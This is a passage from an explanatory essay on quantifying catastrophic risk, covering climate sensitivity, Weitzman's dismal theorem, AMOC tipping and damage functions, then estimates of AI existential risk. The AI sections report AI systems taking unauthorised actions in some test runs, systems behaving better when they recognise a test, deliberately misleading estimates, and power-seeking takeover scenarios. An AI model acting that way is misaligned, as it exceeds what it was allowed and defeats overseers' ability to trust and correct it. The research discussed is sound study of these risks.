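
The choice of prior still affects the top of that range. When Cooper and colleagues started from a uniform prior on sensitivities from 0 to 20 °C, the 90 per cent range became 2.3 to 4.6 °C. With the same prior and only the Pliocene evidence, it ran from 1.9 to 12.9 °C.

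*Observational constraints from global ice-phase fraction indicate moderate climate sensitivity* (Zhou, Dou and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result from satellite data on clouds. As the air warms, ice in clouds turns to liquid water, which reflects more sunlight and so limits the warming. Most climate models start with too little ice in their clouds and so understate this effect. Correcting for it lowered the median estimate of climate sensitivity from 3.2 to 3.0 °C, with a 90 per cent range of 2.2 to 4.5 °C. The correction is based on a relationship across only eight models, though leaving out any one of them made little difference.

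Other recent work points to higher climate sensitivity. Wilson Kemsley, Nowack and Ceppi reached that conclusion by analysing high and low clouds separately in *Recent cloud controlling factor analyses indicate higher climate sensitivity* (2026). Another source of evidence is the Earth's energy imbalance, the gap between the energy the planet absorbs from the sun and the energy it loses to space. Forster and colleagues put it at 0.50 watts per square metre for 1971–2006 and 0.79 for 2006–2018. According to Myhre, Hodnebrog and colleagues (2025), in *Observed trend in Earth energy imbalance may provide a constraint*, models with low sensitivity can't reproduce its growth since 2001. *Climate models with moderate climate sensitivity* (2026) finds that moderate-sensitivity models best match the size of the imbalance, while *Recent Temperature and Energy Imbalance Trends Point to Higher Estimates*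 concludes that recent trends make high-sensitivity models harder to exclude. Two decades is a short record, and cleaner air and natural swings in the oceans also affect the imbalance.

Together, these studies leave the best estimate near 3 °C and make values below 2 °C look very unlikely. They differ on whether the upper limit should be nearer 4 or 5 °C, a much smaller disagreement than in 2009, when the economist Martin Weitzman based an argument on the upper tail.

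### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) used the studies in the IPCC's 2007 report to estimate a 5 per cent chance that climate sensitivity exceeds 7 °C and a 1 per cent chance that it exceeds 10 °C. To allow very roughly for carbon that warming would release from soils and the seabed, he raised these thresholds to 10 °C and 20 °C. He then examined how such small chances of extreme warming affect cost-benefit analysis, in which a government compares a policy's expected cost with its expected benefit.

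Weitzman argued that even if warming follows a thin-tailed normal distribution, nobody knows its standard deviation, and estimating it from limited data produces a distribution with a power-law tail. He thought there could never be enough data on extreme warming to remove that tail.

He next assumed that each extra degree cuts consumption, meaning everything people use and enjoy, by a constant proportion. The last part of the argument is marginal utility, the value of one more unit of consumption, which is higher for poor people than for rich ones. A standard formula for it is c<sup>−η</sup>, where c is consumption and η (eta) is often about 2. If η is 2, halving consumption makes an extra unit four times as valuable. The value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero.

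The table shows a made-up case in which warming has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding 10 °C, each doubling of that threshold makes exceeding it eight times less likely, and every 10 °C of warming halves consumption.

| Warming | Chance of exceeding it | Value of an extra unit of consumption (1 if no warming) | Chance × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 °C | 1 in 100 | 4 | 0.04 |
| 20 °C | 1 in 800 | 16 | 0.02 |
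| 40 °C | 1 in 6,400 | 256 | 0.04 |
| 80 °C | 1 in 51,200 | 65,536 | 1.3 |
| 160 °C | 1 in 409,600 | 4.3 billion | 10,500 |

The average value of an extra unit must be at least as large as every figure in the last column, and those figures grow without limit, so the average is infinite. The expected loss of welfare is infinite for the same reason. A society that followed the calculation would give up almost all it has now to secure slightly more consumption in the future. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem. It depends on the heavy tail. With a normal distribution centred on 3 °C and the same 1 per cent chance of exceeding 10 °C, the figure in the last column for 20 °C is about one ten-millionth, and the figures keep falling at higher temperatures.

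The infinity comes entirely from the temperatures at the bottom of the table, which would boil the oceans and which no climate scientist expects. William Nordhaus, who built DICE, the best-known model of climate and the economy, argued more generally in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if marginal utility has no upper limit. That assumption implies that people should pay any price to remove even a minute chance of extinction, but societies don't spend that way to prevent asteroid impacts. Nordhaus also found that a catastrophe in his model required high climate sensitivity, steeply rising damages, and governments that failed to react as the danger became clear.

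Robert Pindyck, another economist, argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that if marginal utility has a limit, the shape of the tail no longer determines how much spending is justified. A thin-tailed distribution can then justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one if it gives a higher probability to outcomes that are bad but not the worst. He added that limited money has to be divided between climate change and other possible catastrophes, such as nuclear terrorism and pandemics.

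Weitzman replied in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011) that nobody should take the infinity literally. Any limit on the losses removes it, but the answer then depends on where the analyst puts the limit, as the table shows. If consumption stopped falling at 40 °C, at a sixteenth of its present level, all the outcomes beyond that point would contribute 0.04 to the average. If it stopped falling at 80 °C, they would contribute 1.3. An analyst can't use data on ordinary climate damage to choose the limit.

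In the most careful assessment, *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Antony Millner (2013) found that objections to the heavy tail, or to the theorem's relevance for policy, apply only to Weitzman's simplified model and that a fuller model can answer them. The objection to unlimited marginal utility is sound. But accepting it means deciding how bad a catastrophe is, and the usual formulas in climate economics suit this poorly because they were not designed for events that change the size of the population.

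Since 2009, evidence on climate sensitivity has weakened Weitzman's starting point. Forster and colleagues put about a 5 per cent chance on a sensitivity above 5 °C, whereas Weitzman put 5 per cent on one above 7 °C. His argument about unknown standard deviations still applies in principle, but it has much force only if the lines of evidence share a serious error. A more modest claim still holds, which is that a cost-benefit analysis can depend mostly on how it treats a few terrible outcomes. For temperatures the Earth might reach, how to treat those outcomes depends on whether the climate could change abruptly and on what warming of 5 or 6 °C would do to people.

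### Tipping points and the Atlantic circulation

Climate sensitivity describes a smooth response, but parts of the climate may have tipping points, thresholds beyond which a change keeps going by itself. Armstrong McKay, Staal and colleagues (2022) reviewed 16 candidates in *Exceeding 1.5°C global warming could trigger multiple climate tipping points*. Their best estimate is that the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets would begin to decline irreversibly at about 1.5 °C of global warming, though the melting would take centuries to millennia.

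A tipping point for the whole planet's temperature looks less likely, though some researchers have proposed one. *Possible climate transitions from breakup of stratocumulus decks under greenhouse warming* (Schneider, Kaul and Pressel, 2019) describes a simulation in which low clouds over subtropical oceans broke up at about 1,200 ppm of CO<sub>2</sub>, adding roughly 8 °C. Forster and colleagues reply that temperature records of the past 65 million years show no spontaneous instability on that scale, with one possible exception about 56 million years ago, when the world was already more than 10 °C warmer than today. Cooper and colleagues warn of a slower danger, that losing the West Antarctic ice sheet could set off the same feedbacks that amplified the warmth of the Pliocene. Their estimate for this century assumes that the ice sheet remains.

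Scientists have argued most about the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC), the system of currents that carries warm water north through the Atlantic. The water is salty, and when it cools near Greenland and Iceland it becomes dense enough to sink and flow back south at depth. Meltwater and extra rain dilute it, so less of it sinks. A weaker current brings less salt from the south, which makes the water lighter still. Past some point this loop could shut the circulation down, which would cool northern Europe and shift the tropical rains. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the threshold at 4 °C of global warming, with a range of 1.4 to 8 °C. In its 2021 report, the IPCC had only medium confidence that the circulation would not collapse abruptly before 2100.

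In *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation* (2023), Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen estimated that the circulation would collapse around the middle of this century if emissions continue as they are, with a 95 per cent interval from 2025 to 2095. A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances, so its fluctuations become larger and last longer. The Ditlevsens looked for these signs in sea-surface temperatures south of Greenland since 1870, because continuous measurements of the current itself began only in 2004.

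For the simplest kind of tipping point, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line to zero if the pressure on the system grows steadily. One can therefore estimate the tipping date by measuring the rate in two periods and extending the line through the squared rates to zero. In a made-up example, the rate falls from 3 to 2 per year over 60 years, so its square falls from 9 to 4 and reaches zero 48 years later. If the second rate were really 2.4, or 20 per cent higher, its square would be 5.76 and the wait would be 107 years, more than twice as long.

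Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues (2024) examined errors of this sort in *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*. The method assumes a particular kind of tipping point and a steady approach to it. It also treats the temperature of one patch of ocean as a measure of the whole circulation. The early temperature data have large gaps, which researchers fill using statistical methods that can change the size of the fluctuations. When the team varied the data set and the ocean region, the predicted date ranged from 2050 to 8065. They concluded that even if a tipping point is approaching, nobody can reliably date it this way.

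That is a strong objection to the date but a weaker one to the warning, because uncertainty about when a collapse will come doesn't show that it is far off. Later studies have mostly used physical models instead of extrapolating. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) slowly added fresh water to a full climate model until the circulation collapsed. They found that the movement of salt into the South Atlantic gave a warning beforehand. Observations suggest that the real ocean is moving in the same direction, but they gave no date for a collapse.

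Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether the Atlantic overturning circulation could shut down, partly because they describe the same outcome differently. Baker, Bell and colleagues tested 34 models with quadrupled CO<sub>2</sub> or a flood of fresh water. They reported in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes* that winds over the Southern Ocean kept a weakened circulation going in all of them. In *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100 following deep mixing collapse in CMIP6 projections*, Drijfhout, Angevaare and colleagues followed simulations past 2100 and found that the deep, northern part of the circulation shut down in every model under high emissions and in some under intermediate or low emissions. A circulation that has lost its northern sinking but keeps a weak remnant counts as "continued" in the first study and as a "shutdown"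 in the second. The loss of the northern part matters most for Europe's climate. Physical theory can explain how a collapse would happen and which levels of emissions make it more likely, but it can't yet supply a trustworthy probability for this century.

### Damage functions

Economists estimate losses from warming with a damage function, which gives the share of world output lost at each temperature. The DICE model has long used a curve in which losses grow roughly with the square of the warming. In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012), Weitzman kept that curve and added a second term that is tiny at low temperatures and huge at high ones. He chose it so that half of output would be lost at 6 °C of warming and 99 per cent at 12 °C.

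| Warming | Output lost, DICE curve | Output lost, Weitzman's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 °C | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 3 °C | 2.1% | 2.9% |
| 6 °C | 8% | 50% |
| 12 °C | 26% | 99% |

The world has so far warmed by about 1.5 °C, and at that level the two curves are practically the same. As with the power law and the exponential in the death toll example, we have no data from the catastrophic range, where the formulas differ. Weitzman wanted to show that nobody had evidence for the other curve, and he did not claim to have evidence for his own.

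Pindyck drew a harsher conclusion in *Climate Change Policy* (2013). He called the models close to useless for policy because modellers had made up the damage functions without theory or data, and he thought the models' precision misled people about how much anyone knew. He preferred to ask experts how likely a catastrophic outcome is and how bad it would be. In *Some Contributions of Integrated Assessment Models of Global Climate Change* (2017), John Weyant defended the models as useful for comparing policies and for finding out which assumptions drive a result. His argument holds for comparisons at moderate warming, but it doesn't help with the size of the loss at 6 °C, which the modeller assumes.

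Economists have since tried to estimate damages by comparing a country's or region's recorded growth in warmer and cooler years. The results vary widely and can depend heavily on small parts of the data. *The economic commitment of climate change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024) projected that high emissions would cut world income by about 60 per cent by 2100, compared with a world without further warming. Critics found that leaving out faulty data from one country, Uzbekistan, lowered the figure to about 23 per cent. The journal *Nature* retracted the paper in December 2025. Even with perfect data, a hot year in one region is a poor guide to a permanently hotter world, in which many harvests could fail at once and trade could not make up the shortfall.

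Physiology gives a firmer limit, because people shed heat by sweating, which stops working when the air is too hot and humid. Sherwood and Huber (2010) calculated in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* that about 7 °C of global warming would create small zones where anyone outdoors could die of heat on the worst days, even if they were fit and had plenty of water. At 11 to 12 °C, those zones would include most of the places where people now live. The DICE curve puts the loss at that temperature at about a quarter of output, which shows that the formula is being used far outside its proper range. That much warming would require either a climate sensitivity well beyond the IPCC's range or one at the top of the range and more than two doublings of CO<sub>2</sub>.

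### The argument over "Climate Endgame"

Climate change could cause a global catastrophe at lower temperatures if it led to famine, war or the breakdown of states. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *Climate Endgame* that researchers had neglected this possibility. They defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population and severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply, and extreme warming as 3 °C or more by 2100. They did not estimate a probability. They proposed a research programme on how climate change might kill very large numbers of people, how one failure might lead to another, and how societies' existing weaknesses might make things worse.

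Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) objected in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* that climate research already pays too much attention to extreme futures, because so many studies use emission scenarios that have become implausible. Kemp and colleagues replied that catastrophic risks were plausible, neglected and safe to study.

Intermediate emissions can still lead to 3 °C of warming, so the objection about emissions, though good, doesn't remove the risk. For an intermediate scenario, Cooper and colleagues project average warming of 2.5 °C for 2081–2100, with a 90 per cent range of 1.9 to 3.2 °C. Even with their low estimate of climate sensitivity, these figures imply a chance of between 5 and 17 per cent of passing 3 °C. Kemp and colleagues wanted people to study wars and failing governments, which a study that assumes implausible emissions can leave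 out even if it examines the physical effects of 4 °C in detail.

There is little evidence of how societies would respond. Historians have linked droughts and cold periods to the fall of several states, but Degroot, Anchukaitis and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Towards a rigorous understanding of societal responses to climate change* that such research has focused more on societies that collapsed than on the many that coped. Past societies were also poorer and less connected than today's. Wealth and trade help a country through a bad harvest, but dependence on distant suppliers can cause shortages even where the weather is good.

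War is the best-studied of these routes, and the figures for it are expert judgements. For *Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict*, Mach, Kraan and colleagues (2019) interviewed 11 experts who had disagreed in print. Each expert estimated how much of the risk of armed conflict within countries climate had influenced over the past century, and their best estimates ranged from 3 to 20 per cent. They thought that poverty, weak states and past violence mattered more. On average, they put the chance that climate change would substantially raise the risk at 13 per cent for 2 °C of warming and 26 per cent for 4 °C. These estimates cover only conflict within countries, and there is no agreed list of past cases from which to estimate the risk of a war between nuclear powers over food or water.

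## What do estimates of catastrophic risk from AI rest on?

Estimates of climate risk can draw on physics, and estimates of pandemic risk can draw on records of smaller outbreaks. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that there is neither a reference class nor a theory for estimating the chance that people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Some forecasters have tried to build part of a theory by assuming that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider this assumption far shakier than those behind asteroid models. Even if it were right, it would only help estimate when such AI might arrive, not whether people could control it.

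"AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy" compares an unsupported probability of human extinction from AI with a forecast that aliens have an 80 per cent chance of landing on Earth in the next ten years. Nobody would act on that forecast without asking for evidence. The comparison is fair to anyone who offers only a number, but some researchers have tried to support their estimates with a reference class or a theory.

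### Reference classes for superhuman AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looked for past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would outperform people at most kinds of mental work. For each class of events, he estimated how often something comparable to human extinction followed. The table gives his figures for the first fifty years of such AI.

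| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance that one causes human extinction | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0–59% | 2.3% |
| AI incidents so far | Chance of one that kills everyone, by extrapolation | 0–0.1% | 0.07% |
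| Other proposed causes of extinction, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.06% | 0.005% |

Freitas-Groff estimated the chance of extinction by 2070 at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, with averages from 0.03 to 4 per cent, depending on how he combined the classes. He also estimated the share of humanity's resources that AGI might come to control, with averages from 16 to 26 per cent. He expected existential risk to lie between the two sets of figures, because people could permanently lose control of their future without dying out.

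Estimates based on earlier inventions depend heavily on how one counts the inventions. None has caused human extinction, so Freitas-Groff used the Jeffreys prior, which gave an estimate of 0.6 per cent a year from 80 years without nuclear use. The bottom of his range matches a count of about 81 threatening inventions, and the top matches about seven broad categories of them. Counting the same history more coarsely makes the estimate ten times higher.

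Critics call this kind of exercise "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep choosing the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person is relying on. Someone who expects a high risk is probably thinking of what humans did to other animals. Knowing this is useful, but it doesn't settle the argument, because people choose a comparison based on their answer to the main question in dispute. Anyone who picks the species comparison has assumed that AI will compete with people for its own ends, and anyone who picks product defects has assumed that it will stay a tool.

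Most of his figures also assume that superhuman AI has arrived, so they leave open whether anyone will build it, which is half of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. He calls the work rough and asks readers not to treat it as the final word. For AI incidents, for example, he reports a geometric mean of 0.14 per cent, which can't be right because it is higher than the largest figure in the class.

### Carlsmith's six premises

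In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tries to reason from how the technology might work instead of from past cases. He considers one danger, that future AI systems with the wrong objectives may try to gain and keep power because power helps with almost any objective. These systems may be able to make plans, understand what power would do for them, and outperform people at the kinds of work that bring power. Carlsmith divides this argument into six premises about the world by 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones are true.

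| Premise | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
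| Almost all of humanity permanently loses power as a result | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith first published this estimate of about 5 per cent in 2021. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10 per cent.

The total probability of a chain of six steps is very sensitive to small changes in the probability of each step. If every step has a probability of 60 per cent, the total is 5 per cent. At 80 per cent a step it is 26 per cent, and at 90 per cent it is 53 per cent. Carlsmith's original total is equivalent to 61 per cent at every step, and 68 per cent at every step would double it. Few people could say whether their confidence in a claim about 2070 is 61 or 68 per cent. Carlsmith acknowledged that he was assigning subjective probabilities to loosely defined claims.

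The chain therefore doesn't answer the objection that there is no theory. Hellman could base two of the four steps in his nuclear estimate on at least one real crisis, but Carlsmith had no record for any of his six. His chain is a judgement divided into parts, which helps people find out where they disagree. Someone who accepts four of his figures but puts the two 40 per cent steps at 70 per cent gets a total of 16 per cent, and can then argue about those two steps.

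### Dependence between the steps

Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, which is harder to estimate than it sounds. Suppose there is an even chance that advanced AI is hard to control, and that each of six steps has a 90 per cent chance if it is and a 30 per cent chance if it isn't. Someone who considers each step separately will give each a 60 per cent chance and get a total of 5 per cent. The true total is 27 per cent, because the steps tend to happen together.

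An analyst who reasoned correctly would give the first step a probability of 60 per cent and raise the figure at each later step. Once the first step has happened, it is more likely that AI is hard to control, so the second step has a probability of 75 per cent. The probability is 84 per cent for the third step and almost 90 per cent for the last. People who forget to adjust for this will underestimate the overall probability. Someone who already finds the whole story plausible may make the opposite mistake and give every step a high probability without asking what could stop it.

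The estimate also depends on what goes into the chain. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that Carlsmith's framing may push readers towards low estimates. Carlsmith asks what would have to happen for a catastrophe to occur, but one could instead ask what people must achieve to make one extremely unlikely. Lifland cites a similar concern from the AI researcher Nate Soares, who thinks it may be more natural to picture several routes to disaster, any one of which would be enough.

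If a good outcome requires six things to go right and each has a 90 per cent chance, there is a 47 per cent chance that at least one goes wrong. Someone who is fairly confident about every step can therefore arrive at a low or a high estimate of risk, depending on whether the steps lead to disaster or to safety. If estimates made both ways differ a lot, at least some of the step probabilities must be wrong.

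Carlsmith's figure also leaves out every catastrophe that doesn't fit his premises. In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, an online discussion of his work, a commenter quotes him as willing to add a percentage point or two for other kinds of power-seeking, an adjustment he calls unprincipled. The commenter objects that Carlsmith seems very confident, because even then he is about 93 to 95 per cent sure that no such disaster will happen by 2070. The adjustment wouldn't cover people who use AI to kill, or a war that AI helps to start.

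### Routes the chain leaves out

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, try to cover every way in which AI could be involved in killing all or almost all humans. They describe how events might unfold in five categories: unintended killing, and killing intended by a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself.

In the unintended scenario, robots gradually become the main workers, consumers and voters. Because machines have more to spend than people, farmland is converted to solar panels, and most of humanity starves. In the scenario involving states, governments program drone fleets to retaliate automatically when an enemy crosses a fixed line, and each response crosses another line until almost everyone is dead.

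The five categories cover every case by definition, since every killing is either intended or not, and every intention belongs to someone. An analyst could add up the risks across them, but would still have to estimate each one, and the categories don't help with that. Critch and Tsimerman wrote the scenarios to answer people who ask how AI could possibly kill everyone, not to estimate how likely that is.

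*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, a US policy research organisation, assesses the risk by examining how AI might use nuclear war, engineered pathogens or deliberate damage to the climate to kill everyone. The researchers could not describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, but they could not rule one out either. Killing everyone would be immensely hard because people are numerous, adaptable and spread over the whole planet. They concluded that an AI system would need to aim to cause extinction, control important physical systems, and be able to keep running without human maintenance and to deceive or persuade people so that nobody stopped it.

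The first of these conditions, an intent to cause extinction, may not be necessary, since the machines in Critch and Tsimerman's scenario cause it unintentionally. They would still have to run without human help. RAND's analysis fits a sudden attack better than a slow loss of economic and political power, but it tests whether a route to extinction is physically possible, which the scenario about robots and farmland does not.

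The threshold also matters here. A pandemic that killed 90 per cent of humanity would not be extinction, but it would be a global catastrophe. RAND's doubts about extinction therefore offer little reassurance about smaller disasters that AI might help to cause.

### Risk models with measured inputs

In late 2025 researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit research organisation, proposed estimating risks from AI as engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, 2025). They want to be able to say, for instance, that if an AI system scores above a certain level on a test, we can be 90 per cent confident that it will cause over a billion dollars of damage a year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a companion study, applied the method to criminals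 and states that use AI for hacking.

| Step | What the analyst does | In the cyber study |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Chooses an attacker, a target and a method | Nine scenarios, from amateur phishing to state espionage |
| Structure | Splits the risk into number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage | The chance of success is a product over the stages of an attack |
| Baseline | Estimates each factor for a world without useful AI | Incident data and reports, with an expert's review |
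| Indicator | Picks a measurable sign of what AI can do | Two tests of 40 hacking tasks each |
| Uplift | Asks experts how each factor changes if AI can do a given task | Nine people for one scenario, a language model for the other eight |
| Simulation | Draws values from the experts' ranges many times and multiplies them | A distribution of yearly losses in dollars |

The method improves on Carlsmith's chain because some of its inputs are measurements, including the test scores and recorded losses from existing ransomware gangs. But no data link a test score to the number of attacks, so the estimate of uplift, the extra risk that AI adds, comes from judgement.

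Getting those judgements from people was slow. The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, each expert had to give 50 estimates with ranges and reasons, discuss them with the others and then revise them. For the other scenarios, the team told a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different invented experts. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

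The team also used the language model to estimate the ransomware scenario and compared its estimates with the human ones. The two differed by less than 6 per cent on average for the chance of success at each stage, but the language model's figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. These differences multiply through the risk model, so the human estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times as large as the language model's. The language model also sometimes predicted less risk from an AI system that could do harder tasks, which makes no sense because that system could do all the easier tasks too.

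The results suggested that the AI of October 2025 had raised expected losses in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered them in the other two, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The language model's explanation for the decrease was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but Murray and colleagues think part of the decrease came from how the model gave its ranges.

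The team calculated the average of an uncertain quantity as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6

In a made-up example, an attack without AI most likely costs 1 million dollars but could cost anything from nothing to 25 million, with a mean of 4.8 million. For an attack with AI, the language model's estimate has a slightly higher most likely cost of 1.2 million but a narrow range of 0.5 to 3 million, which gives a mean of 1.4 million. The most likely cost has risen by a fifth, but the mean has fallen by 71 per cent because the new range leaves out the most expensive cases. The human experts' estimates, by contrast, became more heavy-tailed as the assumed AI became more capable.

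Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They also acknowledge two weaknesses that matter most for catastrophes. Experts find it hard to estimate extreme losses by intuition, and nobody can calculate the uplift for an attack that hasn't happened yet, because any multiple of a zero baseline is zero. For an unprecedented attack, the analyst has to invent the absolute numbers, which brings back the problem the method was meant to solve.

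### What the risk modellers think is missing

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts. Several of the people who wrote it had worked on the cyber study, so much of its list of open problems criticizes their own work.

Most current risk models treat their inputs as independent, but an AI system that helps with one stage of an attack will probably help with others. Accounting for links between inputs is laborious because the number of possible pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. Risk models are also static, so they don't capture how attackers and defenders respond to each other, sometimes within hours. Adding detail could make a model more realistic, but with poor data it may only make the answer look more precise than it is.

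Jackson and colleagues also point out that any set of scenarios covers only part of what could happen, so the resulting estimates may be lower bounds. The warning is reasonable, but it holds only if the estimates for the chosen scenarios aren't too high. The cyber study assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities and that defenders don't improve in response. Both assumptions raise its estimates, so it is unclear whether its total is a lower bound.

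Validation is the hardest problem on the list, because there are no past AI catastrophes to check a risk model against. Using language models as experts is also circular, because the systems estimating the danger are of the same kind as those that might cause it. Future systems might also give misleading estimates on purpose.

The paper recommends using several rough risk models instead of one elaborate one. If models with different assumptions rank safety measures in the same order, a government can use the ranking even when the models' damage estimates differ widely. The nuclear fault trees were useful in the same way. But developers and regulators also need to know whether the total risk is low enough to go ahead with a new AI system, which a ranking can't show.

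*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of scenarios nobody has thought of. It divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. In its mathematical model, the expected yearly loss from each kind of catastrophe is its average yearly rate multiplied by its average loss. An analyst who looks only at history in effect sets the rate of catastrophes that haven't happened yet to zero.

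They propose a repeated procedure to correct this. One group writes detailed stories of possible catastrophes. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates each story's probability and the losses it would cause. An agency combines and publishes the estimates, and the writers start on the next story. Each round moves an event from the unimagined category to the imagined one. Carpenter and colleagues think this could also calm exaggerated fears, because a vague threat may look much less likely once someone has to spell out how it would happen.

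One precedent cited for estimating AI risk from detailed scenarios is a US terrorism insurance programme that asks insurers to estimate their losses from specific attacks that have never happened. But the programme mainly asks for losses, not for the probability of an attack. Underwriters have experience with losses, since a destroyed building costs much the same whatever destroyed it, but they have no such experience with the frequency of AI catastrophes. Adding detail to a scenario also makes it less probable, even as it makes the damage easier to estimate, so a large collection of precise scenarios may still cover very little of the total risk.

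### Measured precursors

Researchers can now measure some early steps towards a catastrophe. One worry is that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomised trial that tested 153 novices on a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI systems and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet-only group.

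This is some evidence against a large effect, but it is weaker than it looks because the percentages correspond to only four people out of 77 and five out of 76. By a standard approximation, such small numbers are compatible with AI help cutting the chance of success to a fifth of what it would otherwise be, or almost tripling it. The trial also provides no evidence about people who already have laboratory skills.

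Other tests look at whether AI systems keep to their instructions. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, reported that systems took actions nobody had authorised in 10 of 122 test runs. That is 8 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 4 to 15 per cent. Carlsmith had no observed frequency like this for any of his premises.

Turning the measured rate into a probability of catastrophe requires at least two more numbers: how many comparable tasks AI systems carry out, and how often an unsanctioned action leads to disaster. Suppose, for illustration, that there are a billion such tasks a year and that 8 per cent of them involve an unsanctioned action. If one such action in ten billion caused a catastrophe, the risk would be 0.8 per cent a year. If it were one in ten trillion, the risk would be a thousand times lower. By contrast, using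 the top of the measured rate's interval instead of the bottom changes the risk less than fourfold. As with the nuclear false alarms, almost all of the uncertainty comes from a number that nobody can measure, in this case how often an unsanctioned action leads to disaster.

Test runs are also not a random sample of ordinary use. Researchers may choose situations where they expect trouble, which would make the rate too high. Or a system may recognise that it is being tested and behave better, which would make the rate too low. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) reorganises Carlsmith's premises into a longer list of claims, one of which is that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in use. If that is true, good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

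Such results can still improve a risk model. Jackson and colleagues suggest checking a model's individual steps against trials, even if nobody can check its final figure. The biology trial, for example, would be strong evidence against a prediction that AI makes novices ten times as likely to succeed in the laboratory, but almost no evidence against a prediction that it makes them twice as likely.

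These measurements go out of date quickly. Murray and colleagues report that GPT-4o could solve 12.5 per cent of the tasks in Cybench, one of their two hacking tests, in May 2024, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55 per cent by October 2025. The biology trial used systems from the middle of 2025, which newer ones had replaced by the time the results appeared. Old results can also overstate the risk if safeguards have since improved, so one can't just adjust every figure upwards. Unlike the rate of asteroid impacts, an AI system's failure rate describes one version under one set of safeguards, and developers may change both within months.

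Repeating the tests for every new system would help, but it is becoming harder to estimate what AI adds to a risk, because researchers need to know how often people succeed without it. Jackson and colleagues expect such data to become scarce as attackers build AI into their ordinary work, until only experiments with recruited volunteers may be able to provide it.

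## Can expert judgement and forecasting tournaments fill the gap?

The models of nuclear war and AI described so far all contain numbers that nobody can measure, so analysts estimate them by judgement. Expert elicitation is a structured way to collect and combine such judgements from specialists. The largest exercise of this kind for catastrophic risks is the XPT, the 2022 tournament that supplied some of the pandemic estimates above. Narayanan and Kapoor reject its figures as a basis for policy but think it is the best-run forecasting exercise on existential risk.

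### How the XPT worked

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone and then worked in teams. Each team wrote the best arguments for its median forecast and for higher and lower ones. In the later stages, experts and superforecasters could read and answer each other's arguments. The institute offered prizes for accurate forecasts and for arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

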